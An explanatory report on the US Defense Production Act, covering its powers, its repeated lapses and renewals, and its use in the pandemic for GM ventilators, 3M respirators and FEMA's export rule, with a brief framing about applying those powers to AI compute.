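# The Defense Production Act in the COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2021 Chip Shortage, and What Its Use Suggests for AI Compute

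## The Defense Production Act and the two shortages

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, a term that now includes preparing for emergencies. Congress passed it in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. It allows the federal government to put its orders ahead of other customers', decide where scarce goods go, pay for new factories and compel companies to hand over information. Two administrations used the act to get ventilators, masks and vaccine inputs during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2021 the Commerce Department held it in reserve while pressing chip companies for supply data. Both episodes are relevant to AI because the government could apply the same powers to compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialized chips in data centers) that companies use to train and run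 AI models.

### Masks, then chips

The medical shortage developed within weeks. The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of medicines and medical equipment for public health emergencies. Within a month of the pandemic's start, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had sent out most of the stockpile's protective equipment, according to *Defense Production Act* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was receiving requests for millions of gloves and N95 respirators, fitted masks that filter at least 95 percent of airborne particles. These requests far exceeded domestic supply, and officials worried that ventilators would run out too. Much of the problem was that the United States relied on foreign makers for many of its gowns and gloves, and countries all over the world were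 now bidding for the same goods.

The chip shortage took longer to appear. Carmakers cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when sales collapsed, and chipmakers gave the capacity to producers of laptops, phones and other electronics, which were selling well to people stuck at home. Car sales then recovered sooner than carmakers had planned, and by late 2020 carmakers could not buy enough chips. Ford, General Motors and others idled plants at times in 2021, sometimes because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars. Most of the missing chips were made on older process nodes (generations of chip manufacturing technology, named by a length in nanometers), and chipmakers had little reason to build new factories for those.

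The federal government was a large buyer of respirators and ventilators during the medical shortage, so it had contracts to which it could apply the act's powers. But hardly any of the chips that carmakers lacked were meant for a federal buyer.

### The three titles still in force

The 1950 act had seven titles and allowed the president to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those powers lapse after the Korean War, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), Congressional Research Service testimony to a House subcommittee. Titles I, III and VII remain.

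Title I covers priorities and allocations. Officials can put a priority rating on a contract, which makes it a rated order, and the supplier must fill it before unrated orders if it cannot fill both on time. The supplier usually cannot refuse a rated order, because the statute lets the president "require acceptance and performance" from any person he finds capable of the work, though the regulations allow some practical exemptions. Levin notes that the government can also give priority to a contract between two private parties, such as a main contractor and its subcontractor. This power is the basis of flow-down, in which a rating passes from the main contractor to its suppliers and on to theirs. Read broadly, it might also have supported a rating on a carmaker's order for chips, if an official with the authority had been willing to call the order necessary or appropriate to the national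 defense.

The other half of Title I is the allocation order, which GAO says can take three forms. The government can make a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. It can order a company to take or stop an action, or to divert materials and facilities to another purpose. It can also cap how much of a resource may go to a given use. An allocation order can therefore bind a company that has sold the government nothing, which makes it the more intrusive tool. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship" (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

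Title III provides capacity funding, meaning government money that pays companies to expand production, without compelling them to do so. The funding can take the form of loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to purchase, subsidies, or equipment that the government installs in private plants. The restraints are procedural. For purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine that the item is essential, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the funding is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. If spending under one such determination would exceed $50 million, Congress must authorize it and the responsible committees must receive 30 days' written notice. The president can waive all of these requirements during a declared national emergency, such as the one that began on March 13, 2020.

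Title VII contains various general provisions, including one that lets the president obtain the information he needs from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department holds that power and uses it for industrial base surveys, which are questionnaires that companies are legally required to answer. An ordinary request for information (RFI) is a published questionnaire that companies may answer or ignore. The department knew the chip industry far better than the medical supply industry. It had completed an assessment of US chip design and manufacturing in 2019, whereas officials told GAO in June 2020 that their only assessment of health and medical resources dated from 2011.

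Title VII also protects companies that cooperate. A voluntary agreement lets competitors coordinate in an emergency and gives them a legal defense if their joint action would otherwise break antitrust or contract law. A separate provision protects a company from lawsuits for damages by customers whose orders it delayed to fill a rated order.

Agencies used these tools very unevenly in the pandemic. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that through September 2021 they made one voluntary agreement, placed 73 priority-related contracts and orders, and backed 60 projects to expand domestic production, some of them under laws other than the DPA.

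### How a pandemic came under "national defense"

All of these powers depend on Title VII's definition of "national defense". The definition was originally military, but Congress has widened it repeatedly. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, traces the change to the end of the Cold War, when the idea of national security was itself being reconsidered. The term now covers military and energy production, stockpiling, space, and homeland security, which Congress added in 2009. It also covers emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. This provision matters for a pandemic because it extends the DPA to natural disasters and human-caused events short of an armed attack.

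Officials had used the wider meaning before COVID-19. After the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA issued 515 rated orders and contracts between August 25 and November 30 for work that included building housing and restoring electrical systems. On March 13, 2020, the president declared both a national emergency and a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. The Stafford declaration covered the whole country, so governors did not each have to request one. The DPA was arguably available even earlier, because its definition refers to preparedness activities and does not mention a declaration.

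### Who holds the powers

The statute names the president, but presidents hand most of the work to departments. The standing arrangement is Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. It splits Title I among six cabinet secretaries by subject:

- Agriculture has food and the resources for producing it.
- Energy has all forms of energy.
- Health and Human Services has health resources.
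- Transportation has civil transportation.
- Defense has water resources, an oddity given how much else the Pentagon does under the act.
- Commerce has all other materials, services and facilities, and computer chips fall here.

Before a secretary can use Title I for a program, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to national defense. For most civilian emergencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes that determination. The 2012 order delegates Title III more broadly, letting the head of any agency that buys for national defense carry out funding actions, while the Secretary of Defense manages the account that pays for them. But only the president can make the determination required before purchases and subsidies.

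HHS had therefore held Title I power over health resources for eight years when the pandemic began. In 2008, GAO had recommended that civilian departments consider approving programs and rating contracts before an emergency, for items they were likely to need. The departments later reported that they had procedures for this in place or under review. Even so, GAO found that HHS entered the pandemic with limited experience using the act.

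Three executive orders in March 2020 then gave the health and homeland security departments specific authority for the pandemic. Later accounts sometimes date the orders by their publication in the Federal Register, a few days after the president signed them.

| Order | Signed | Published | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13909 | March 18, 2020 | March 23 | Let the health secretary decide nationwide priorities and allocations for the health and medical resources needed against COVID-19, in consultation with Commerce and other departments |
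| 13910 | March 23, 2020 | March 26 | Addressed hoarding and price gouging of goods such as protective equipment and disinfectants |
| 13911 | March 27, 2020 | April 1 | Let the health and homeland security secretaries expand production capacity for goods such as protective equipment and ventilators, and delegated further powers under Titles I and VII |

The delegation to the Department of Homeland Security mattered because FEMA is part of that department. Another order in August 2020 extended the health secretary's Title I authority to essential medicines and their ingredients.

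### An act with an end date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The four permanent sections cover the limit on wage and price controls, the shield against lawsuits, voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign investments. During a lapse, officials could still bring competitors together to coordinate, but they would have no authority to rate a new order, fund a factory, or compel an answer to a survey.

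The renewal of the Defense Production Act (DPA) that Congress passed in 2018 ran to September 30, 2025. Congress passed neither a funding bill nor an extension by that date, and the government shut down the next morning. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts October to November 2025 as one of at least two lapses in the act in the past 40 years; another ran from October 1990 to August 1991. During the shutdown, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *How Does the Government Shutdown Impact the U.S. Industrial Base?* that agencies could sign no new DPA contracts without a renewal and that existing contracts might run late.

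The president signed the law that ended the shutdown on November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law moved the DPA's expiry to January 30, 2026. After the 1990–91 lapse, Congress retroactively authorized the missing months. The Congressional Research Service records the 2025 lapse but does not say whether the November law covered it retroactively, so the legal authority for any order issued under the expired provisions in those six weeks would be uncertain.

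In December 2025 the annual defense authorization act moved the DPA's expiry date to September 30, 2026. Congress extended it again before that deadline, in a stopgap funding law called the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. The Senate passed the law 90–6 on August 8, the House cleared it 370–48 on September 1, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law funds the government to December 11, 2026, and Section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends the DPA to the same date.

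The act did not lapse again that autumn, and the White House kept using it. In October the president invoked it to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, TIME).

As of December 5, 2026, the DPA's powers are in force but expire in six days. On November 30, Congress still had no funding measure to follow the current one. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap looked most likely, with the administration reportedly suggesting March 31 as its end date and some Democrats preferring February. New funding would not by itself extend the DPA, because the act's expiry date is in its own section, apart from the appropriations, and the drafters would have to change it again. A House bill would renew the act to September 2031 and change some of its terms. It left committee on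 a 41–0 vote in April 2026, but by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

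## Priority orders for ventilators

Between March and September 2020, HHS and FEMA put priority ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.3 billion. Nine were for ventilators and accounted for more than two-thirds of that value. The best known went to General Motors (GM), after President Trump publicly accused the company of stalling. GM said it was already working as fast as it could, so its contract is a useful test of whether compulsion speeds up production.

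### What a rated order requires

The procedures for rated orders that HHS published in the Federal Register (2015) applied in 2020. The current version, eCFR's *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024), keeps the same steps but allows shorter deadlines. Most rated orders attract no attention. The Defense Department estimates that it places about 300,000 a year, according to an August 2020 White House report on the act's use in the pandemic.

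A rated order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized person and a statement that the supplier has to follow HHS's rules. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates. The two rating levels are DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. HHS can also issue a directive, which normally outranks either rating.

The supplier then has to accept or reject the order in writing. It normally has 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency orders, the 2015 rule cut this to two days. The buyer can now set a shorter limit in an emergency order, as low as six hours if the disaster has already happened and 12 hours if it is imminent.

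Acceptance is the default. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot plead that unrated customers got there first, although it can plead an earlier rated order of equal or higher rank. Unless HHS directs otherwise, it may also refuse an order for any of these reasons:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale or payment.
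- The supplier does not sell the item or cannot perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would violate another HHS rule or order.

A carmaker that had never sold a ventilator could apparently have refused a priority order for that reason. HHS might therefore have had to override its own standard exemption to force an order on GM.

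The rules leave price mostly to the parties. A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but a new product from a converted factory has no comparable orders, so the buyer and supplier still have to negotiate a price.

### Who waits, and who gets the parts

Suppose a factory makes 100 ventilators a week and has two unrated orders, one from a hospital chain and one from a distributor. HHS then places a rated order for 200 ventilators, due at the end of week 4.

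| Order | Units | Due at end of | Finished without a rating | Finished with HHS's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain, unrated | 300 | Week 3 | Week 3 | Week 5 |
| Distributor, unrated | 200 | Week 5 | Week 5 | Week 7 |
| HHS, rated | 200 | Week 4 | Week 7 | Week 4 |

The factory works for the hospital chain for two weeks and switches to HHS's order for weeks 3 and 4. It then builds the chain's last 100 ventilators in week 5 and the distributor's 200 in weeks 6 and 7. It can wait until week 3 to start HHS's order because a supplier must change its schedule only as far as the rated order's delivery date requires. If HHS had asked for delivery by the end of week 1, the factory would have had to reject that date and offer week 2.

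In every version, the factory makes 700 ventilators in seven weeks. The rating changes only the order of delivery. HHS gets its ventilators three weeks sooner, and each of the other customers waits two weeks longer for its order to be completed.

Flow-down can increase the number of ventilators built. Suppose now that the factory has the workers and space to assemble 150 ventilators a week but can get only 100 valves. Its supplier makes 150 valves a week and sells the other 50 to a company that builds industrial pumps. HHS orders 600 ventilators, due in four weeks. The factory must put HHS's rating on its own valve order, and the supplier must fill that order before the pump company's. The factory now gets 150 valves a week and delivers all 600 ventilators on time. Without the rating, it would have built 400. The pump company gets no valves for those four weeks. The valve supplier must also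 put the rating on its metal orders, as must each supplier further down the chain.

A priority rating increases ventilator production only if parts are the bottleneck and someone outside the ventilator business is using them. If the supplier's other customer also made ventilators, the rating would move production from one plant to another without increasing the total.

Flow-down covers parts, packaging, services and operating supplies used up in production. It does not automatically cover production equipment, so a company must apply to the Commerce Department for permission to rate an order for machinery. This gap is awkward for anyone converting a car-parts plant. If a company cannot buy parts in time, it must use its own inventory, which it can restock with a rated order within 90 days.

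Willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would hardly deter a large manufacturer, but the government can also ask a court to order it to comply. The act protects a company that complies from customers' lawsuits, even if a court later strikes down the rule it followed. In the first example, the distributor could not collect damages from the factory for its two lost weeks.

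### General Motors, March to August 2020

GM had no ventilator business before the pandemic. On March 17 and 18, 2020, a coalition of chief executives called Stop the Spread arranged calls between GM and Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle that was making about 200 portable ventilators a month. GM had staff at Ventec's plant the next day and announced the partnership on March 20, as Roll Call's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act* recounts. Some of Ventec's suppliers could not make parts fast enough, so GM turned to its own suppliers. It found sources for hundreds of parts in a little more than a week, according to IndyCar's *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020).

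The talks with the government went less smoothly. Ventec, not GM, was negotiating. Its chief strategy officer told the Associated Press that FEMA had asked several times since March 22 how many ventilators the company could build and at what price, but had not settled on any numbers. He warned that this could slow the expansion because Ventec did not know how many machines it had to build (Krisher, 2020, *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*).

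The White House had planned to announce a deal that week but balked at the cost. The New York Times reported on March 26 that the price was $1 billion for as many as 80,000 ventilators. *President Trump Apparently 'Orders' GM To Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Act* (George, 2020) reports that the price included several hundred million dollars up front to convert a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. That evening Trump said on Fox News that he did not believe New York needed 30,000 or 40,000 ventilators.

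By the next morning, Trump wanted the ventilators built immediately. On March 27 he tweeted that GM had promised 40,000 ventilators "very quickly" but was now offering only 6,000, in late April, at top dollar. Ventec said it had changed its numbers and prices only because government agencies had asked for a range of both. GM then announced that it would build the machines at Kokomo and could start shipping in April, although it still had no federal contract. About four hours later Trump invoked the act, according to Medical Xpress' *Trump invokes defense powers to order GM to produce ventilators* (2020).

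In the White House memorandum *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company*, Trump told the health secretary to use all his authority under the act to make GM "accept, perform, and prioritize" ventilator orders. The memorandum left the number of ventilators to the secretary and did not mention a price or a delivery date. It was therefore an instruction to place a rated order, not a rated order itself. Krisher (2020) reports in *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days* that GM and Ventec did not learn how many ventilators the government wanted until late on March 29 at the earliest.

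The contract came on April 8, 12 days after the memorandum. GM agreed to supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). GAO's later list gives the contract's value as $476.1 million and its date as May 4, though GAO could not verify every date.

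The government paid about $16,300 per machine. Ventec had been quoting about $18,000, and a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. Ordinary bargaining over a much larger order could have produced the small discount from the earlier federal price.

Two Illinois hospitals received the first ventilators in April, and a third shipment reached the Chicago area on April 18. GM was scheduled to deliver just over 600 ventilators that month and almost half of the order by the end of June. GM delivered the last one on time on August 31, and Ventec took over running the Kokomo operation, General Motors (2020) announced the next day.

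### The other ventilator contracts

On April 2, Trump signed another memorandum, this time to help six companies, including General Electric (GE) and Medtronic, get supplies for ventilator production, according to The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract*. He had wanted to make GM accept the government's order, but the worry here was that willing manufacturers would run short of parts, which is the problem flow-down is meant to solve. HHS gave GE and Medtronic rated contracts within two weeks.

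GE contracted to supply 50,000 ventilators, built with Ford, by July 13, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE*. Philips received the largest contract by value, for 43,000 ventilators by the end of the year, according to Law360's *GM, Philips Getting $1.1B For Coronavirus Ventilators* (2020).

| Contract | Value | Ventilators | Average price | Final deadline in 2020 |
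|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Ventec | $489.4 million | 30,000 | about $16,300 | End of August |
| GE and Ford | $336 million | 50,000 | about $6,700 | July 13 |
| Philips | $646.7 million | 43,000 | about $15,000 | End of December |

These averages are not a fair ranking of the three deals, because Ford and GE were building a simplified machine.

In July 2020, a House oversight subcommittee argued that the government had overpaid Philips by as much as $500 million, because an earlier federal contract had priced a similar Philips ventilator at about $3,300. Philips disputed the finding. The rule against charging more than for a "comparable" order offers little protection here, since the two sides can disagree about which machines are comparable.

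GAO counted 180,906 ventilators across all nine contracts, at an initial cost of $2.34 billion, which included some accessories. The two partnerships with carmakers accounted for nearly 80,000 of these, or about 44 percent. Established medical equipment companies were to supply most of the rest.

The number of these ventilators that were delivered is less certain. The summary of GAO's audit cites officials who said that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 had been delivered by September 2020, but in the body of the audit, an HHS official says only that "the majority" had. HHS did not give the auditors detailed delivery records. It had also cut two of the contracts because demand had fallen, which is hard to reconcile with the higher claim unless the officials were leaving out the canceled ventilators.

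HHS announced on September 1 that it was canceling some of its remaining orders because the Strategic National Stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators ready to send out, according to KFF Health News' *With Stockpile Full, HHS Cancels Ventilator Contracts* (2020). Philips lost the rest of its order. Weeks earlier, the White House had forecast a stockpile of 191,000 by the end of September.

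### Most of the machines missed the spring peak

On March 27, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said he expected the state's epidemic to peak around mid-April. His estimates of how many ventilators New York would need then ranged from 30,000 to 37,000. GM planned to make about 600 in all of April. Its contract required only a fifth of its ventilators by June 1, and GE and Ford had until July.

The White House report nevertheless credits the act for the fact that "no American in need has gone without a ventilator." The delivery dates make that credit hard to accept for the spring. Hospitals got through the peak mainly with ventilators they already had and others from the existing stockpile, and they needed fewer than officials had feared. Health Secretary Alex Azar himself credited stockpile deployments with keeping hospitals in states such as New York from running out.

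The new ventilators were still worth having as insurance against a later wave, since nobody knew in April how bad the autumn would be. But they would have served that purpose without the few days saved in March.

### Did compulsion speed anything up?

GM said on March 27 that the order "does not change" its plans or schedule. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support its claim. Hours before Trump signed the memorandum, GM had said it could start shipping in April, and it did. The White House report gives 17 days from the memorandum to the first production, while GM counts one month from its first call with Ventec to its first deliveries. Both periods end in mid-April, but the White House's leaves out the nine days in which GM studied Ventec's machine and lined up suppliers.

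Some White House officials seem to have agreed with GM. They acknowledged that the timeline would not shift much because GM still had to reconfigure its factory, according to a CNN report cited in Maryland Matters' *Trump Reluctantly Invoked an Obscure Wartime Power. Here's What It Means*. The contract was not especially demanding either. Trump had complained that GM was offering only 6,000 ventilators in late April, and the contract HHS then signed was for 6,132 by June 1.

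A priority rating helps most when a factory is busy with other customers' orders, which is another reason to doubt that the rating did much inside GM's Kokomo plant. GM had halted car production because of the pandemic, so the plant had little or no other work for the ventilators to displace.

The White House, by contrast, called the GM order a "forcing function" in its report, and Trump's adviser Peter Navarro said that GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to the investment at Kokomo. GM did commit before the memorandum, but only after a morning of hostile tweets from Trump, who had been talking about the act for more than a week. The public record cannot rule out that the threat of an order pushed GM to go ahead without a contract, even if the order itself came too late to matter. Still, GM had been hiring suppliers and spending its own money well before that morning.

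A better argument for the order is that the memorandum may have sped up a federal contract. Ventec's chief executive said the company would need government money to pay its parts suppliers and expand its own production. Any firm federal contract would have met that need, whether or not it was rated, but the government had spent the week unable to settle on a quantity or a price. If the memorandum saved time, it probably did so by making officials decide on those terms.

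Access to parts is the most plausible benefit. A GM-Ventec ventilator had more than 700 components, and other manufacturers were trying to expand at the same time. When Azar announced the contract, he said that issuing it under the act was helping manufacturers get supplies (Michigan Public, 2020). The help came late for GM, which had already found its suppliers before it had a rated contract. It may have mattered more to the makers covered by the April 2 memorandum, whose problem was getting parts.

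Neither the White House's account of its ventilator orders nor GAO's audit names a supplier that prioritized a part because of a rating. The federal procurement database identified only four of the 25 rated contracts as rated, and GAO concluded that much was unknown about how well the powers had worked. Ratings also help much less when every ventilator maker has one, and they cannot create more of a material that is scarce everywhere, as mask makers found with meltblown filter fabric.

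Ford, which Trump's March 27 order did not cover, offers a rough comparison with GM. It had already volunteered to help GE increase production. GE and Ford finished their 50,000 ventilators seven weeks after their original deadline, at about the time GM finished its 30,000, according to Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020). Their machine was simpler and GE's contract was also rated, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a rating. It does suggest that a carmaker could convert a factory on a similar timescale without a presidential order naming it.

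The ratings had a clearer effect on which buyers were supplied first, because they put the national stockpile's order ahead of the states' orders. Several governors complained that spring that they were bidding against one another, and sometimes against the federal government, for ventilators and other supplies.

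## Allocation orders and export limits for masks

A priority rating applies only to an order for goods. In the spring of 2020, many of the masks officials wanted belonged to private sellers who had no contract with the government, and some were shipping them abroad. An allocation order could still cover these masks, because it controls who may have goods and for what use.

Suppose a distributor in Miami has sold a million respirators to a hospital group in Brazil. To obtain them by using a priority rating, FEMA would have to order and pay for them itself. With an allocation order, FEMA could forbid the shipment without buying anything, and the distributor would have to find an American customer.

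The three forms of allocation order could each apply to masks:

- To reserve capacity, FEMA could make a manufacturer keep half of next month's production free for rated orders that FEMA has not yet placed.
- To direct or forbid a use, FEMA could make the manufacturer send hospitals the respirators it had meant for construction companies, or forbid it to export them.
- To cap a use, FEMA could let the manufacturer sell construction companies up to 10 percent of its respirators and no more.

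The government had hardly used its allocation power since the Korean War, when it divided steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers, and FEMA was not ready to use it in 2020. The act requires any agency with Title I powers to publish rules for using them. FEMA published its rules on May 13, five weeks after its allocation order for masks took effect. The dates appear in the August revision of that order, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020).

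3M shifted most of its American-made N95 respirators to health workers without an allocation order. Before the pandemic, American health care customers used about 10 percent of the N95s that 3M made in the United States, and the rest went to industry and retailers. 3M (2020) told its customers that by April 3 it was sending more than 90 percent to health workers.

### The 3M dispute

3M, a Minnesota manufacturer, is the world's largest producer of N95 respirators. GAO lists a $172.9 million rated contract between HHS and the company, dated March 26, 2020. Trump signed a memorandum about 3M on April 2, even though that contract was already in place.

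In the White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*, Trump told the homeland security secretary to act through FEMA and use "any and all authority" under the act to acquire as many N95 respirators as FEMA decided were needed from any appropriate 3M subsidiary or affiliate. The order did not mention exports. Trump then tweeted that "we hit 3M hard today", according to Fox Business' *3M working to meet Trump's demands for more masks*.

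On April 3, 3M (2020) said the administration had asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. This request was separate from Trump's order, although some news reports, including IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* (2020), described it as part of the order. Global Trade Alert's *Request that 3M not export respirators manufactured in the United States*, an entry in a database of trade restrictions, classes it as a request that the government could not legally enforce. FEMA would have had to issue an allocation order to make it binding, and had not yet done so.

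3M welcomed the priority for FEMA's orders but objected to the export request. It said that cutting off health workers in Canada and Latin America, where it was a critical supplier, would have "significant humanitarian implications". It also expected other countries to retaliate by holding back their own respirators, as it said some had already done. The United States would then have fewer respirators than before. MedTech Canada, an industry group, warned that the move could restrict trade when patients on both sides of the border needed supplies, according to FDAnews' *White House Orders 3M to Stop Exporting Respirators*.

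3M and the administration settled on April 6, four days after the memorandum. The company agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plant in China, and to keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. In return, 3M (2020) announced, the administration promised to help remove export and regulatory restrictions that stood in the way. Trump said the dispute had ended "very happily," as quoted in Law360's *Trump Unveils Deal With 3M To End Mask Production 'Saga'* (2020).

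### Why each side needed the other

Trump's memorandum covered 3M's affiliates, but the United States could not force China to allow respirator exports. That same week, 3M had needed Chinese approval to send 10 million respirators to the United States.

By its own figures, 3M was making 35 million N95 respirators a month in the United States and 1.1 billion a year worldwide, which leaves about 57 million a month for its foreign plants. The April 6 agreement called for imports averaging 55.5 million a month, nearly everything those plants were making at the time, although 3M was adding capacity.

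An export ban, by contrast, could have kept at home only some of the 35 million respirators that 3M made in the United States each month. If China had stopped its shipments in response, the United States would have lost more respirators than it could have gained. 3M's argument is weak on one point, because the company did not explain why China, where most of the respirators at risk were, would retaliate for a ban that hurt Canada and Latin America. But China was already deciding how many respirators could leave the country, and an American ban would have made it harder for Washington to ask for more.

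3M needed the government too. Federal agencies were among its largest customers for respirators that spring, and it wanted their help with imports. It also had good reason to avoid a binding export ban.

The White House later presented the episode as a case where compulsion worked. In its August 2020 report on the act, it said that 3M "initially resisted prioritizing the needs of the American people" and that the memorandum directed the company to maximize production. The memorandum contains no such instruction. The report's claim about imports is better supported, since they had reached 169 million by then, slightly more than 3M had promised.

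Trump's pressure may well have increased that number. The Chinese approval that 3M secured in the week of the memorandum covered only 10 million respirators, but on April 6 the company committed to importing more than 16 times as many. But the administration had asked for more imports the previous weekend, and 3M was already arranging them, so some of the increase would probably have come anyway. The government got these respirators through a bargain in which it gave up its demand on exports.

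### FEMA's export rule

The agreement with 3M did not cover other exporters. On April 3, during the dispute, Trump signed a separate memorandum directing FEMA to keep five types of protective equipment for domestic use. FEMA's allocation order took effect on April 7, and the agency published it on April 10 without the usual public comment period, citing the urgency of the pandemic.

The order, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), covered N95 respirators, other disposable filtering respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. Exporting these goods required FEMA's approval unless an exemption applied. Trump said he wanted to stop brokers, distributors and other intermediaries from diverting equipment overseas.

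US Customs and Border Protection applied the rule in three steps:

1. Customs officers held an outgoing shipment of covered goods and notified FEMA.
2. FEMA weighed domestic need against the effects on supply chains, humanitarian concerns and foreign relations. It also considered the quantity and quality of the goods and any signs of hoarding or price gouging.
3. FEMA let the shipment go, sent it back for domestic use, or bought it with a rated order. It could also split a shipment among these options.

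FEMA promised to decide within a "reasonable time" but set no deadline. Exporters who broke the rule faced the act's usual penalties, but a separate law against illegal exports was a much stronger deterrent because it carried up to 10 years in prison.

From the start, the rule exempted manufacturers that had held continuous export agreements with foreign customers since at least January 1, 2020, and had distributed at least 80 percent of their domestic production of an item in the United States over the previous 12 months. For example, a company with such agreements that made 100 million surgical masks in the United States and distributed 85 million of them there could keep supplying its existing foreign customers. If it had distributed only 75 million there, FEMA would review its exports. The test applied to each item separately, so a company could be exempt for masks but not for gloves.

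FEMA added 10 more exemptions in a notice that applied from April 17 and appeared in the Federal Register (2020) on April 21. They covered:

- shipments to Canada or Mexico for use there
- transfers from American companies to their own or affiliated facilities abroad
- donations by nonprofit groups to foreign charities or governments, for free distribution
- materials going abroad for assembly into medical or test kits for sale in the United States
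- sealed medical and test kits that contained some covered items
- foreign goods passing through the United States
- shipments to US territories
- shipments to American military addresses, embassies and other diplomatic posts
- diplomatic shipments from foreign embassies and consulates to their home countries
- shipments by or for the federal government

For the first four of these, and for goods in transit, the exporter had to file a letter with customs certifying the purpose of the shipment. FEMA could withdraw any exemption, and customs could still hold a shipment if officers suspected the exporter of abusing one.

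The exemption for Canada and Mexico reversed the position the administration had taken with 3M two weeks earlier. FEMA reasoned that a shortage of protective equipment for workers there could interrupt supply chains that American industries relied on. The exemption for transfers within a company would also have helped a multinational such as 3M. FEMA set no condition on what the foreign affiliate did with the masks. After these changes, the rule mainly restricted independent traders, newer exporters and manufacturers that sold a large share of their output abroad.

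FEMA revised the rule on August 10 and extended it to December 31, keeping all 11 exemptions. The revised rule limited the respirators it covered to surgical N95s and the gloves to nitrile ones, because industrial respirators and other gloves were no longer so scarce. This change removed reusable respirators and the other disposable types. FEMA also added surgical gowns with higher levels of protection. A second extension kept the rule in force until June 30, 2021, and added certain syringes and hypodermic needles, according to the American Hospital Association's *FEMA extends rule limiting scarce PPE resources to domestic use* (2021).

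### What the rule achieved

The export limits' effect on supply is largely unknown. Neither FEMA's August revision nor GAO's audit counts the shipments that customs held, sent back or released. The White House's list of actions under the act includes an April 10 FEMA memo "compelling sale" of respirators in shipment, but doesn't give the quantity or the seller. Some exporters may have canceled foreign sales before customs stopped them, and a count of detained shipments would miss those.

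There is also little evidence of retaliation. When 3M said on April 3 that some countries had already stopped exports, FEMA's rule was not yet in force, so those countries cannot have been responding to it. Neither the White House nor GAO names a country that later cut off supplies because of the rule. 3M's warning may still have been right, because the administration dropped its demand on the company within days and exempted Canada and Mexico soon afterward. FEMA cited diplomatic harm as a reason for several exemptions. Foreign complaints about the act returned in 2021, this time over vaccine inputs.

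### Hoarding and price gouging

The government used section 102, another part of Title I, against the stockpiling of masks inside the United States, which the export rule did not prevent. Trump had invoked section 102 in his executive order of March 23. Two days later, HHS designated 15 categories of scarce supplies, including N95 respirators, surgical masks, gloves, gowns, portable ventilators and disinfectants.

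Once HHS had designated an item, nobody could accumulate more of it than a business, person or household reasonably needed, or accumulate it to resell above "prevailing market prices". Charging a high price was therefore not an offense by itself under this section, because prosecutors also had to show that the seller had accumulated the item. The price standard was also hard to apply in a shortage, when the market price itself might have multiplied.

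The Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate investigations across the country. GAO found at least two announcements of charges against people for hoarding medical supplies. In one case, the department seized more than 100,000 face masks, 10,000 surgical gowns, nearly 2,500 isolation suits and more than 500,000 pairs of gloves. The department also pursued price gougers and seized counterfeit and defective products arriving from abroad.

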